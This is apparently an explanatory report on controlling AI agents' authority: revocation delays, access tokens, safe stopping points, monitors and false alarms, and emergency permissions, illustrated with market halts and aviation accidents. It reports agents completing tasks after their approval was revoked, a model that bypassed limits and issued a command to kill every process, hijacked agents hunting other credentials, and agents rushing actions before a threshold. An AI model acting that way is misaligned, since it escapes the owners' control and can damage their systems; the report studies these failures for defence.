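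| Model | Silent | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 / 0 / 9 | 16 / 2 / 18 | 26 / 1 / 9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 / 0 / 2 | 10 / 6 / 20 | 33 / 0 / 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 / 3 / 7 | 1 / 11 / 24 | 2 / 9 / 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18 / 4 / 0 | 0 / 10 / 13 | 18 / 3 / 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 / 2 / 2 | 0 / 8 / 28 | 24 / 2 / 10 |

Each model had 36 runs per condition. Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some requests, so its results come from a selected set of tasks.

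GPT, Fable and Sonnet acted without authority in 76 of 94 runs when they received no signal of the change, compared with 1 of 95 when they received a notice. The first figure overstates their carelessness, because their tools could not detect 22 of the 36 changes. The agents could have found the other 14 by reading the current state, but GPT still completed 8 tasks without authority in those cases, and Sonnet completed 9.

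The status tool made a large difference only for GPT, which checked after the change in 34 of its 36 runs and acted without authority in 2. Sonnet checked in 12 runs, and the number of runs in which it acted without authority fell from 32 to 24. Qwen never checked, and its results barely changed. A company that restricts an agent should therefore send it a message about the change rather than wait for it to check.

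Even a notice sent promptly can arrive too late. Qwen completed 15 tasks without authority in the notice condition. In 12 of them, it sent the change together with the preparatory step, before the notice could reach it. LangChain, a framework for building agents, can create the same problem for any model. The model requests an action, a person approves it later, and LangChain carries it out without checking whether the facts have changed. In 23 test runs where the owner changed something in the meantime, LangChain applied all 28 requested changes. With an added check at the point of action, the system refused all 28.

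A task can continue after an action is refused. In the service experiment, Santos-Grueiro also ran every task with a service that enforced the rule. For each model, 42 of those runs left a permitted way to finish, such as renewing an outdated approval or completing a missing step. GPT found it in 30 runs, Fable in 29 (every run in which its provider let it answer), Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9.

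In a longer test, agents had to fix old bugs in a programming library, test the fix and publish it. After an agent had read its approval to publish to production, the owner revoked that approval without telling the agent. When the release system checked only that the target was unchanged, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published in all 12 of their runs. Their code passed its tests, so an evaluation based only on results would have counted all 12 runs as successes.

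When the release system also checked the approval, it refused all 12. The agent then published to a staging site, a separate copy for testing, in 11 of those runs and stopped in the other. The instructions had named the staging site as the alternative, and the owner had approved it separately, so the agents didn't have to work out what was still allowed. A company could prepare its server agent the same way, for instance by telling it to write a recommendation for the engineer whenever the system refuses a restart.

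These experiments don't show how often agents act on outdated approvals in ordinary work. Santos-Grueiro wrote the tasks and the rules, and ran each service task only once per condition. The enforcement results also follow from the design, because the protected services applied the same rule that he used to score the runs. The evidence that notifying the agent reduces unauthorized completions is stronger. The reduction also appeared in pairs of runs that were identical until the change, with the notice arriving before the agent had written anything. In 34 such pairs, Sonnet's unauthorized completions fell from 29 without a notice to 0 with one.

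### Tokens and conditional access

Many services check an access token when an agent acts, rather than consulting the owner of an approval each time. An access token is a piece of data that the agent obtains from an identity service and presents with each request. It often carries a digital signature and an expiry time, which let the receiving service verify it without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but if the company revokes the agent's access, a service that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting the token until it expires.

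Suppose the server agent's tokens last 60 minutes. If the company revokes the agent's access just after it receives a token, the agent can make up to 1,200 more calls at its usual rate. Five-minute tokens would reduce that to 100 but require twelve times as many renewals. The receiving service could instead check every request with the issuer, which makes revocation almost immediate but adds load and makes each action depend on the issuer being available. Control Room's cache is a compromise between these two methods, since it keeps each answer for seconds instead of an hour.

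Conditional access issues a token only if certain conditions are met, such as a risk score no higher than a set maximum. Microsoft offers it in Entra, its identity service. In its basic form, a detector can block an agent's next token by raising the agent's risk score above the maximum, but the current token works until it expires. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation lets participating services reject a token early after certain events, such as an account being disabled. The enforcement delay then depends on how quickly each service is notified of the event. Other services accept the token until it expires.

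When the company suspects a hijacking, it should both revoke the agent's tokens and cut off its model. The restart script would continue after a Control Room stop, but it fails once the services reject its token. An agent that has lost its token but still has a model can look for other credentials, such as a password it read in a log file.

A narrower token reduces the damage that can be done when a revocation arrives late. When the approval and the resource belong to different services, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation for one exact action. The reservation works once, expires quickly, and names the version of the resource that the agent may change, so an attacker who gets hold of it can take only that action. It can still outlast a revocation. If it lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is accurate to within ε, the resource service may accept it up to τ +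 2ε after the approval service issued it.

A reservation's lifetime can be very short. With 16 programs working on different records, at least 95% of the actions finished within 100 milliseconds on cloud machines, and all finished within a second. When all 16 tried to change the same record, only one succeeded. Its change gave the record a new version number, which made the other reservations useless, so a longer lifetime would not have helped.

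### Stopping partway through a task

Stopping an agent as fast as possible can itself cause harm. Suppose the server agent is moving a million customer records to a new database in 100 batches that take 30 seconds each, and an alarm sounds during batch 41. If the system cuts the agent off immediately, some records from that batch may be in both databases and others in only one. If the website has already switched to the new database, more than half the customers may be unable to log in.

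An epoch check can cause this too. The first 40 batches go through under the old authority, then the enforcement point rejects the next one because the epoch number has changed. Each decision is correct by itself, but together they break the company's database.

A safe stopping point is a place in the task where the system still works if nothing further happens. In the migration, the end of each batch can be one. Each batch has to be a transaction, meaning the database keeps either all of its changes or none. The system needs a record of which batches are complete, stored where the agent can't edit it. The website must also be able to check both databases, or stopping cleanly between batches 41 and 42 will still lock customers out.

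Waiting for the end of the batch adds up to 30 seconds to the enforcement delay, about as much as Control Room's cache does. The company could instead make the whole migration a single transaction. Stopping it would then leave nothing half-finished but could discard nearly 50 minutes of work, and the migration might block other programs from using the records while it runs.

Companies already make choices like these in their commercial products. Omni's developer page *Cancel AI job* explains that canceling a queued job takes effect at once, while a running job stops after its current iteration. Once a job has started delivering its results, nobody can cancel it. According to Galtea's *Cancel a job*, a running job stops at its next checkpoint and starts no new work, but the system doesn't undo what the job has already done.

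Undoing the work takes more preparation. The company has to keep the old database intact until the migration is complete. If customers have placed orders in the new database, the company must copy those orders to the old one before rolling back, or it will lose them. Some effects can't be rolled back. If the agent emailed customers about the move, the company can only send a correction.

Rollback also requires authority, which the agent may have just lost. One solution is a separate recovery program that has permission only to finish the current batch or reverse the migration. If the alarm concerns the environment and the agent is probably sound, the company could instead give the agent a single-use reservation for the same purpose. A hijacked agent shouldn't get one, because it could corrupt the records while appearing to restore them.

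The type of alarm should therefore determine how abruptly the agent stops. If the server agent has restarted services slightly too often, it can finish its batch. If someone has used a decoy password, the agent should probably stop immediately, even if that damages a migration, since the data may be going to an attacker. The company has to write these rules in advance and test the states an interruption can leave behind, because an engineer woken at night can't easily work out which half of a database is safe to use.

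It also has to confirm that the work has stopped. In *unexpected behavior in background responses api*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Sanjeet (2025) describes canceling a background job on the Azure OpenAI service. A few minutes later, the service listed the job as completed and returned the full result. A volunteer moderator replied that this was a known limitation. This is one user's report, but a good reason not to rely on a status label. In the migration, the engineer can check whether the number of records in the new database is still rising.

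## False alarms that take authority away

In the earlier cost comparison, a needless pause of the server agent cost $200, which made pausing worthwhile even when more than 99% of alarms were false. The $200 figure might be right when little is happening, but the cost depends on what the agent was doing, who was relying on it, whether the engineers still trust the alarm afterward, and how many other agents the same detector restricted at the same time.

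### Lost work and OpenAI's session pause

A severe restriction can stop most of an agent's useful work. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a guard that checks each tool call against a policy written for Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. In a read-only deployment, the share of harmless tasks that agents completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. No attack or legitimate task that needed to change something succeeded. The loss varied by type of work. In one part of the benchmark, agents completed about 75% of harmless tasks with or without the guard, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

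Read-only access doesn't remove every danger. The guard checks tool calls, so it can't stop an attack that does its harm through the agent's written answer. In customer service and travel, such attacks succeeded in 30.2% of guarded episodes, compared with 41.0% of unguarded ones.

After a false alarm, a pause does less harm than a permanent restriction if somebody lifts the pause quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a monitor for a model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had withdrawn the model from internal use after it took unwanted actions that the company's evaluations had not anticipated, and it added the monitor and other safeguards before restoring limited access. The monitor reviews the whole course of a session for signs that the model is bypassing a user's limits or a safety boundary. If it finds any,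 it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and may let the model continue if the alarm was false.

The first version of these safeguards was deliberately conservative. OpenAI has since tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions, and says this did not weaken them. Before restoring access, it replayed a small set of environments in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged every miss to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating may be partly due to luck.

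That test is little help in judging false alarms, because OpenAI chose the environments for their past misbehavior. The company did not publish a false-alarm rate, the number of sessions the monitor had paused, the length of the pauses, or the share of paused sessions that users resumed. It also gave no figures from before and after the tuning, so outsiders can't check whether the monitor now misses more misbehavior.

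The length of the pauses matters as much as their number. If a session runs for M hours on average between false alarms, and each one stops it for W hours, the share of time it spends working is:

M / (M + W)

If a false alarm occurs every 50 hours of work and the user responds within five minutes, the model works 99.8% of the time. If the user is asleep and takes nine hours to respond to every alarm, that falls to about 85%. The company could recover most of the lost time by having someone answer alarms at night, without changing the detector.

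### Harm from an absent service

Lost work means a task finishes late or not at all. The harm is greater when other people rely on the agent to keep something running. Shutting down a whole model could disrupt critical services that depend on it, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them. A company that uses such a model would still need to know which of its services would fail if the model stopped.

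Suppose the services that the server agent looks after hang at random, about once a day in total, and the agent normally restarts them within a minute. A false alarm takes away its restart permission for L hours while nobody is on duty. On average, L/24 services will hang during that time, and each will stay down for about L/2 hours, until the restriction ends. The expected outage is therefore:

(L/24) × (L/2) = L²/48 hours

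A one-hour restriction causes about 75 seconds of outage on average. An eight-hour restriction causes 80 minutes, 64 times as much. This is a strong argument for keeping restrictions brief and reviewing them promptly rather than leaving a doubtful one in place until morning.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that false alarms and hung services occur independently. In practice, they often have the same cause. Losing a data center, for example, makes many services hang at once, and the restarts that follow set off the alarm.

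### Alarms that people ignore or bypass

Axelsson feared that false alarms would lead security officers to ignore real ones. Requests for permission seem to have a similar effect on users of coding agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. When the agent presents a plan for the whole task, users reject 39% of the plans. People may read plans more carefully because they see fewer of them, although a plan also contains more to disagree with than a routine command.

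Many users go further and remove the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving certain shell commands in advance, and most of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. Sixty-two percent had either bypassed permissions or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. These figures show how readily people switch off a safeguard that interrupts them, although the prompts are routine questions rather than crisis alarms, and Anthropic was using the figures to promote its automatic alternative.

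Bypassing the detector is worse than ignoring its alarms because it removes the check on every later action, including dangerous ones. Bypassing can also make a strict detector catch fewer crises than a milder one. Suppose crises are equally common whether or not the detector is on. A strict detector that catches 95% of crises while on, but that annoyed users disable in a quarter of sessions, catches about 71% overall. A milder detector that catches 85%, and that users disable in only 5% of sessions, catches about 81%.

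Forbidding engineers to disable the detector would keep coverage high, but they might move the work to another account or to an agent that the company doesn't monitor. The number of exceptions engineers request or create for themselves is a better early warning than coverage. If that number rises after the company tightens a threshold, the measured detection rate no longer reflects the company's actual protection.

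### One detector, many agents

A company that runs 100 agents will probably use the same detector for all of them. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of a false alarm each day, and the engineers can take over the work of five agents by hand. If the alarms are independent, more than five will occur on the same day only about once in five years. If every false alarm has a cause that affects all the agents, all 100 will lose their authority together about once every 100 days. Both cases average one false alarm a day, but in the second case each shared failure leaves 95 agents' worth of work that nobody can do.

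False alarms often share a cause, since many agents run the same software and detectors receive the same updates. Sophos, a security company, examined a week of blocks by its behavioral detection software for Windows in June 2026 and found that AI agents were setting off blocking rules during ordinary work. Agents install software, operate browsers and try another approach when the first fails, and some of this looks the same as an intruder's activity. Sophos considers the rules to be working as designed. But if a popular agent adopted a new way of working that matched one of those rules, the same block could affect every company that used both the agent and the Sophos software.

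Antivirus software has already failed in this way. In April 2010, a McAfee update caused its antivirus software to misidentify a file that Windows needs as a virus and quarantine it. Windows XP computers around the world restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections, and some Rhode Island hospitals turned away emergency patients who did not have serious injuries. Each computer had followed its instructions correctly, but all of them had downloaded the same faulty update.

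The stopping mechanism can also restrict agents that never set off an alarm. MuleSoft claims that most platforms can stop one agent only by shutting down the software environment it runs in, which takes every healthy agent in that environment offline. MuleSoft has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a switch for stopping individual agents, but a company can easily test it by stopping one agent and counting how many others go offline.

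To limit the damage, the company can try each new detection rule on a few agents first, recording alarms without acting on them. It can also cap automatic restrictions. After five agents have dropped to Read-only within ten minutes, for example, further alarms might move agents only to Supervised and call an engineer. The cap is risky because 20 simultaneous alarms may mean that someone has attacked all 20 agents through a shared weakness. Actions that nobody can undo, such as overwriting a backup, should therefore stay blocked for any agent with an alarm, even after the cap is reached.

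### The trading halts of 2015 and 2016

Stock exchanges have long used automatic restrictions, and they record every one. US share prices fell sharply at the opening on August 24, 2015. Staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, found that within 15 minutes, over a fifth of the companies in the S&P 500 and over two-fifths of those in the Nasdaq-100 had fallen to a price at least 10% below their last close.

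The rule triggered that day, called limit-up/limit-down, sets a band around a security's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that security pauses for five minutes. That October, Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015) at the asset manager BlackRock called the day the first real test of the reforms that followed the 2010 "Flash Crash".

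That morning the rule produced 1,278 halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds whose shares trade like a company's but whose value comes from the securities they hold. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts, but the 327 that did averaged 3.2 each, so one pause was evidently often not enough to settle a price.

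Some of these price falls were misleading. Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said that some of the products appeared to have traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings, as Markets Media reported. One explanation is that a different safeguard had delayed the opening of many shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Nearly half the securities that the funds held were not yet trading there, so traders struggled to work out what the funds were worth. If so, the delays helped create the price swings that set off the second safeguard. But delayed openings can't be the whole explanation. InvestmentNews notes that a large fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 was also extremely volatile, although every Nasdaq share opened on time.

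The same chain reaction could occur among agents. If an alarm pauses the agent that updates a shop's stock figures, the agent that orders new stock will soon be using outdated figures, and its orders may look abnormal enough to set off another alarm.

China's experience a few months later was worse. On January 4, 2016, its exchanges began using a breaker for the whole market. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day. The index fell enough to trigger both on the first day. On January 7, it fell 5% within about 15 minutes of the opening. Within a minute or two of trading resuming, the loss reached 7% and the market closed. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days.

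China's regulator said that the breaker was not the main cause of the fall but had produced a "magnet effect", in which a known threshold draws trading toward it. Someone who plans to sell tomorrow but sees the market down 4% may sell today for fear of being locked in. That sale pushes the price closer to the threshold and gives the next person the same reason to hurry. Subrahmanyam modeled this theoretically in 1994. The incentive was especially strong under the Chinese thresholds because, after the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market.

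The evidence that price limits pull prices toward them is mixed. In 2003, Cho and colleagues found that share prices in Taiwan accelerated as they approached the daily upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower limit. Arak and Cook found no such pull in US Treasury bond futures in 1997, and some sign that the limits calmed prices. Abad and Pascual also found no pull on the Spanish exchange in 2007. A price that reaches its limit there starts a short auction, so sellers have less reason to fear being locked in.

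The Chinese case doesn't establish a magnet effect, because investors had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency and weak economic data. Shanghai's main index fell more than 5% on January 11 and more than 6% on January 26, after the breaker had been removed. The market-wide breaker in the United States has thresholds at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. It stopped trading on four days in March 2020, but the market didn't fall 13% on any of them. A magnet effect therefore seems possible but not inevitable, and more likely when the next threshold is close and its consequences are severe.

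An agent could face a similar incentive if it knew the threshold, needed the permission to finish its task, and could act sooner than planned. A server agent that knows it will lose its restart permission after ten restarts might restart services it is unsure about while it still can. Or it might stop at ten and ask for help. Trading studies can't show which is more likely, so the company should test its own agent with and without knowledge of the limit. The company can also weaken the incentive by making the first restriction mild and easy to reverse.

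### Air France 447

Even a correct alarm can lead to a harmful restriction. On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot, which depended on the probes' readings, disconnected. The alarm was correct because the readings had become unreliable. The flight controls also switched to a mode without their usual protection against a stall, the loss of lift when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle.

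The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The airspeed readings were initially invalid for only about a minute. French investigators found that the crew had not understood the situation, and that pilots had little training in flying manually or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

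A more accurate detector would not have helped, since the harm came from the handover. The earlier cost formula leaves this out because it treats a justified restriction as free. If C_handover is the damage that a restriction causes during a real crisis, restricting the agent is worthwhile only when:

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_omit − C_handover)

In the earlier example, a missed incident cost $200,000 and the threshold for pausing was about 0.1%. If handing the work to an unprepared engineer during a real crisis would cause $190,000 of damage, the threshold rises to about 2%, so the company should no longer pause on an alarm with a precision of 0.9%. If the handover would do as much damage as the crisis, even a perfectly accurate alarm would not justify it.

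The company can reduce the damage from a false alarm by preparing the people who take over. An engineer who has left every restart to the agent for a year will be slow at it during an outage, so the engineers should sometimes do the work by hand. The alert should also tell them which permission the agent has lost, why, and which task it was doing.

### Steering or stopping

Steering avoids most handovers by letting the agent keep working. When a check finds a dangerous action, the system blocks it and, unlike a plain block, gives the agent feedback that points toward a safe way to continue. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), for example, the agent receives the guard's objection and decides whether to refuse the task or revise its action. If it revises the action, the guard checks the new one too.

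Check Point, a security company, argues that steering should be the usual response and a kill switch the last resort. The Finnish trade publication ETN reports that in Check Point's own tests, offering agents a safe alternative stopped attacks about as well as blocking dangerous actions. Agents offered an alternative also finished their tasks almost as often as agents with no protection. Check Point ran these tests in a research environment, not on a commercial product, and ETN's report contains no figures.

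An academic experiment offers some support. In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) record how data moves through an agent's work and check each movement against written policies. When the agent breaks a policy, it receives feedback specific to that policy and situation. On the AgentDyn benchmark, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without a defense. The increase in completed tasks is plausible, since an agent diverted by an attacker may also fail at its real task, but the result comes from one benchmark.

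*ClawSentry* (2026), by contrast, reports results that favor blocking. It compares three responses to a package that its monitor has flagged, on the same 60 cases. When the package was blocked outright, fewer attacks succeeded and more tasks were completed than when the agent got feedback while it worked. The difference in attack success was 2.06 percentage points, or little more than one case in 60, so the two responses may be equally good. Blocking had a much larger advantage over only warning the agent, at 16.09 points. A warning leaves the decision to an agent that may already have read the attacker's instructions.

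Whether to block or steer an agent probably depends on what the detector has found. A malicious package is of little use to the agent, so blocking it does almost no harm. Steering is better suited to an agent that has chosen a dangerous method for a legitimate task. Check Point similarly recommends an immediate, automatic stop for an agent that an outsider has hijacked, and steering for the much more common agent that pursues its task too eagerly. A hijacked agent could also use detailed feedback to find an action that the guard allows.

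*Designing for Doubt* (2026) compares using a guard that checks agents at runtime with only instructing them to be careful. The runtime guard was safer in all seven model families and left the agents much more useful. The paper concludes that the trade-off between safety and friction depends on how well the guard distinguishes between cases, and that companies can adjust this trade-off to the risk they accept.

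Graded restrictions are a compromise between steering and a full stop. Each time *SafeHarness* (2026) confirms an attack, it restores the agent's files and memory to the last checkpoint and removes one more class of tools. It removes destructive tools first, then network tools and tools that run programs, until the agent can only read. The agent can therefore still do some useful work after one detected attack. The fixed order is a weakness if the attacker wants data, because the agent can still use the network after the first alarm, and restoring a checkpoint doesn't retrieve data already sent.

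Steering also needs a limit, or a determined agent could keep trying. Anthropic explains that when Claude Code's auto mode reaches its limit on blocks while running without a user interface, it ends the process because there is nobody to ask. At its false-block rate of 0.4%, harmless work would reach the limit of 20 blocks per session after about 5,000 checked calls on average. False alarms alone could therefore end a long overnight job, unless the limit accounts for the job's length.

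The company could refuse the server agent's eleventh restart, tell the agent to write up the problem for the engineer, and leave its other permissions alone. If the agent keeps requesting the same restart, it drops to Supervised.

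## Giving an agent more authority in an emergency

Sometimes an agent's normal permissions are too narrow for the problem. In the outage described earlier, the cloud provider loses a data center at 3:20 a.m., and the payment database goes down with it. The server agent is allowed to restart services, but that can't bring the database back while the data center is down. Somebody has to rebuild it from a backup in another data center, and the agent can do this only if it is given more authority.

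### The cost of waiting for approval

Withholding a permission during a real emergency costs more with every minute. If the outage costs the company $1,000 a minute and the engineer needs 25 minutes to wake up, log in and work out what has happened, making the agent wait costs $25,000. Restoring the database needlessly might cost $2,000 in rented machines and staff time.

The earlier cost comparison applies here too. The cost of failing to act is the loss per minute times the minutes spent waiting for the engineer. If the engineer would always decide correctly, granting the permission immediately costs less than waiting when the probability of a real emergency exceeds 2,000 / 27,000, or about 7%. If the engineer takes two minutes to answer, the threshold rises to 50%. The argument for expanding the agent's authority automatically is therefore strongest where people are slow to respond.

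An attack can leave even less time. If an intruder is copying customer records through an open port, closing the port after 25 minutes may be too late to protect any of them. The agent could close it in seconds, but it would need more authority than it normally has to change the firewall rule.

An emergency can also cut off the people who would give approval. In October 2021, a faulty maintenance command took down the network connecting Facebook's data centers, and its services disappeared from the internet for about six hours. The failure broke many of the internal tools engineers needed to repair it, and some engineers had to work on the equipment in person at the data centers.

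Hospitals accepted this argument long ago. The doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict access rules, so clinicians need a way around them in an emergency. In a crisis, having the information matters more than keeping it private. But clinicians bring years of training to the decision to bypass the rules, and they answer for it afterward.

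### Rare conditions and lasting effects

The main argument against expanding an agent's authority in an emergency is that emergencies are rare, so the company would have little evidence of how well the agent uses its extra powers. After n successes and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. If the agent handles three real emergencies correctly, that upper limit is 63%. Thirty successful rehearsals would lower it to about 10%, but only if the rehearsals resemble real emergencies.

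Shajari distinguishes between valid and applicable evidence. An outage or a market crash may take an agent outside the conditions it was tested in, which in his model weakens the case for the authority it already has. A company that wants to expand the agent's authority in response to the same event needs separate evidence, from tests of the emergency action under emergency conditions.

Emergency powers can also have effects that outlast them. If the agent can change firewall rules for an hour, it can open a port that stays open after the hour ends. If it can create accounts, it could create one that keeps working after its emergency access expires. The company therefore has to find and check everything the agent changed, which is much easier if the agent was only allowed to restore one database than if it had general administrator rights.

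Emergencies also make some mistakes more harmful. Overwriting a backup is worse during an outage, when it may be the only good copy. The Facebook case is also a warning, because the staff had permission to run the maintenance command and the tool that should have blocked it had a bug.

### Break-glass access

Break-glass access leaves the decision to a person. Suppose a doctor needs the record of an unconscious patient whom another ward has been treating. The system denies access but offers an override. The doctor selects it and enters a reason. The system opens the record for a limited time and logs what the doctor reads. Afterward, a reviewer checks whether the emergency justified the access.

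Companies use similar procedures for their servers. Some keep a powerful emergency account ready, with its password in a safe. Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025), in *The Data Enclave Advantage*, a white paper that promotes a new data-access design, object that anyone who steals such an account can use its powers even when there is no emergency. They recommend an emergency account with no permissions of its own, which staff can use only to request temporary access. Several people must approve the request. The system then immediately alerts the security team, grants the permissions for a short, fixed period, and withdraws them automatically.

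Their main example is a breach at Microsoft, in which they say the attacker got in through an old test account that had accumulated permissions over the years. The breach is good evidence against permanent permissions in general, but it doesn't show that emergency accounts are especially dangerous.

Requiring several approvers can also make approval too slow for an emergency. If two engineers each have an independent 90% chance of answering within ten minutes, the chance that both do is only 81%. Asking three such engineers and accepting any two approvals raises the chance of getting enough answers in time to 97%.

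The review afterward is supposed to deter misuse, but it works only if emergencies are rare. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions. In one month, staff used the exception more than 295,000 times. They opened the records of about 54% of the 99,352 patients this way, and 43% of the 12,258 users did so at least once, averaging about 56 times each.

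Rostad and Edsberg concluded that auditing the log for misuse was infeasible. At one minute per entry, reviewing a month's exceptions would take about 4,900 hours, or the full-time work of roughly 30 people. Many entries also gave a standard or uninformative reason, so a reviewer would often have had nothing to judge. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* simulated a large hospital and found that checking even a few percent of such entries was a very large job.

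The figures suggest that ordinary permissions didn't match the work, but they don't show that staff abused the system. Rostad and Edsberg used the more informative reasons to identify needs that the hospital could meet without granting exceptions. A company should read its own log the same way. If the server agent needs emergency permission to restore a database three times a week, the company should either make restoration a normal permission, with suitable checks, or find out why its databases keep failing. Asking the agent to write a reason for each request won't solve the review problem, because a language model can produce a fluent reason for almost anything.

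Some break-glass designs include refusals that nobody can override, even in an emergency. For an agent, the authority ceiling serves this purpose.

### When the emergency itself changes permissions

In criticality-aware access control, an approach from Gupta, Mukherjee and their co-authors, the system detects a critical event and changes people's permissions without waiting for a request. This saves time when the person who could help doesn't know about the emergency or doesn't know which permission to ask for.

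An early version could handle only one emergency at a time. The later version uses a probability model to plan responses to several at once. Wu and colleagues' hospital scheme builds on this work by sorting emergencies into groups, usually one for each patient or piece of equipment. Staff handle the emergencies in each group one at a time, while other staff work on other groups. Emergencies in the surroundings come first, so if there is a fire in intensive care, staff bring it under control before treating the patients it affects.

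Within a group, the system chooses the order with the best chance of success. Each response has a probability of working, p, and a duration, t. Other active emergencies make it less likely to work and slower, by an influence factor σ. In the hospital example:

p′ = (1 − σ) × p

t′ = (1 + σ) × t

Suppose a patient has a headache and a fever. Treating the headache works 90% of the time and takes one minute. Treating the fever works 95% of the time and takes two minutes. While both are present, σ is 0.2. These are the two possible orders:

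| Order | Chance that both treatments work | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Headache first | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 68.4% | 1.2 + 2 = 3.2 minutes |
| Fever first | 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 68.4% | 2.4 + 1 = 3.4 minutes |

The chances are equal, so the system chooses the faster order and treats the headache first. It then gives the selected doctor or nurse only the permissions for that response, and withdraws them when the emergency ends or its time limit passes.

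The calculation depends on accurate inputs, and the case study tests it on invented ones. The fixed priorities could also be wrong. In the same example, a patient in cardiac arrest must be treated within eight minutes, and the rule makes the patient wait while somebody spends about three minutes putting out a fire. That may be right for a large fire but wrong for a small one that another person could handle.

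Wu and colleagues also prove that the system grants emergency roles only in an emergency state. The proof relies on the function that reports the state, so if a faulty smoke sensor makes that function report a fire, the system will grant those roles as designed.

Two simultaneous emergencies that each expand an agent's authority may be more dangerous together than separately, because the agent gets everything that either expansion allows. For example, permission to read a backup and permission to open a firewall port might each be reasonable, but together they would let a hijacked agent send the customer database to an outside address. When both emergencies restrict the agent instead, the company can avoid this problem by permitting only what both restrictions allow.

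The hospital scheme reduces this risk by giving each person only one emergency role at a time. For an agent that can start helpers, the limit should cover the agent and all its helpers together, because ten helpers with one role each could still combine their powers.

### Proof of the emergency and limits on disclosure

*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) describes a newer hospital design that builds on a system in which patients decide who may see their records. A patient may be unable to consent in an emergency, so the design requires measurements from medical devices in place of consent, and then opens only part of the record.

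The clinician logs in, identifies the patient with a biometric such as a fingerprint, and attaches sensors that measure heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level. Fixed rules convert the sensor readings into one or more emergency states, such as cardiac arrest or stroke. A table written in advance links each state to the relevant categories of medical history. The system requests a signed token from a separate authority, which specifies the clinician, the patient, the permitted categories and an expiry time. The record system releases only the matching entries and logs the use of the token.

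In a simulation with 500 record entries, this method released from 7% of the entries (for low blood sugar) to 22% (for trauma). With 1,000 entries, the range was 4.5% to 14.6%. An ordinary break-glass override might have opened the whole record. But the records were synthetic, and the simulation measured only how much the system withheld, not whether a doctor would have needed any of it. For example, a severe drug allergy matters in nearly every emergency, and a mistake in the table could hide it.

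The check on the evidence is also limited because the authority that signs the token receives the emergency state and a digital fingerprint of the readings, but not the readings themselves. The fingerprint can reveal whether somebody altered the readings later, but not whether a loose sensor caused the low oxygen reading or somebody faked it.

The server agent could use the same two limits. Evidence that the payment database is down would allow it to work on only that database, however urgent the outage. The company would also have to list in advance what the agent needs for the repair, and test whether the list is complete.

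### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how a false signal can activate automated authority. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, so its nose tends to rise more when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. If the angle of attack became too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

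In Boeing's first design, MCAS acted only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, where an aircraft can approach a stall without a high g-force. To do this, Boeing dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, which gave the software about four times as much authority and let it act on less evidence. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

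On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. Because of the false reading, MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain raised it again with switches on his control wheel. Each time, MCAS stopped for five seconds and then started again, able to move the stabilizer by up to another 2.5 degrees. This happened more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

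A different crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. They switched off the motor that moves the stabilizer and landed safely. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, and its safety analysis had assumed that a crew would react correctly to a false activation within seconds.

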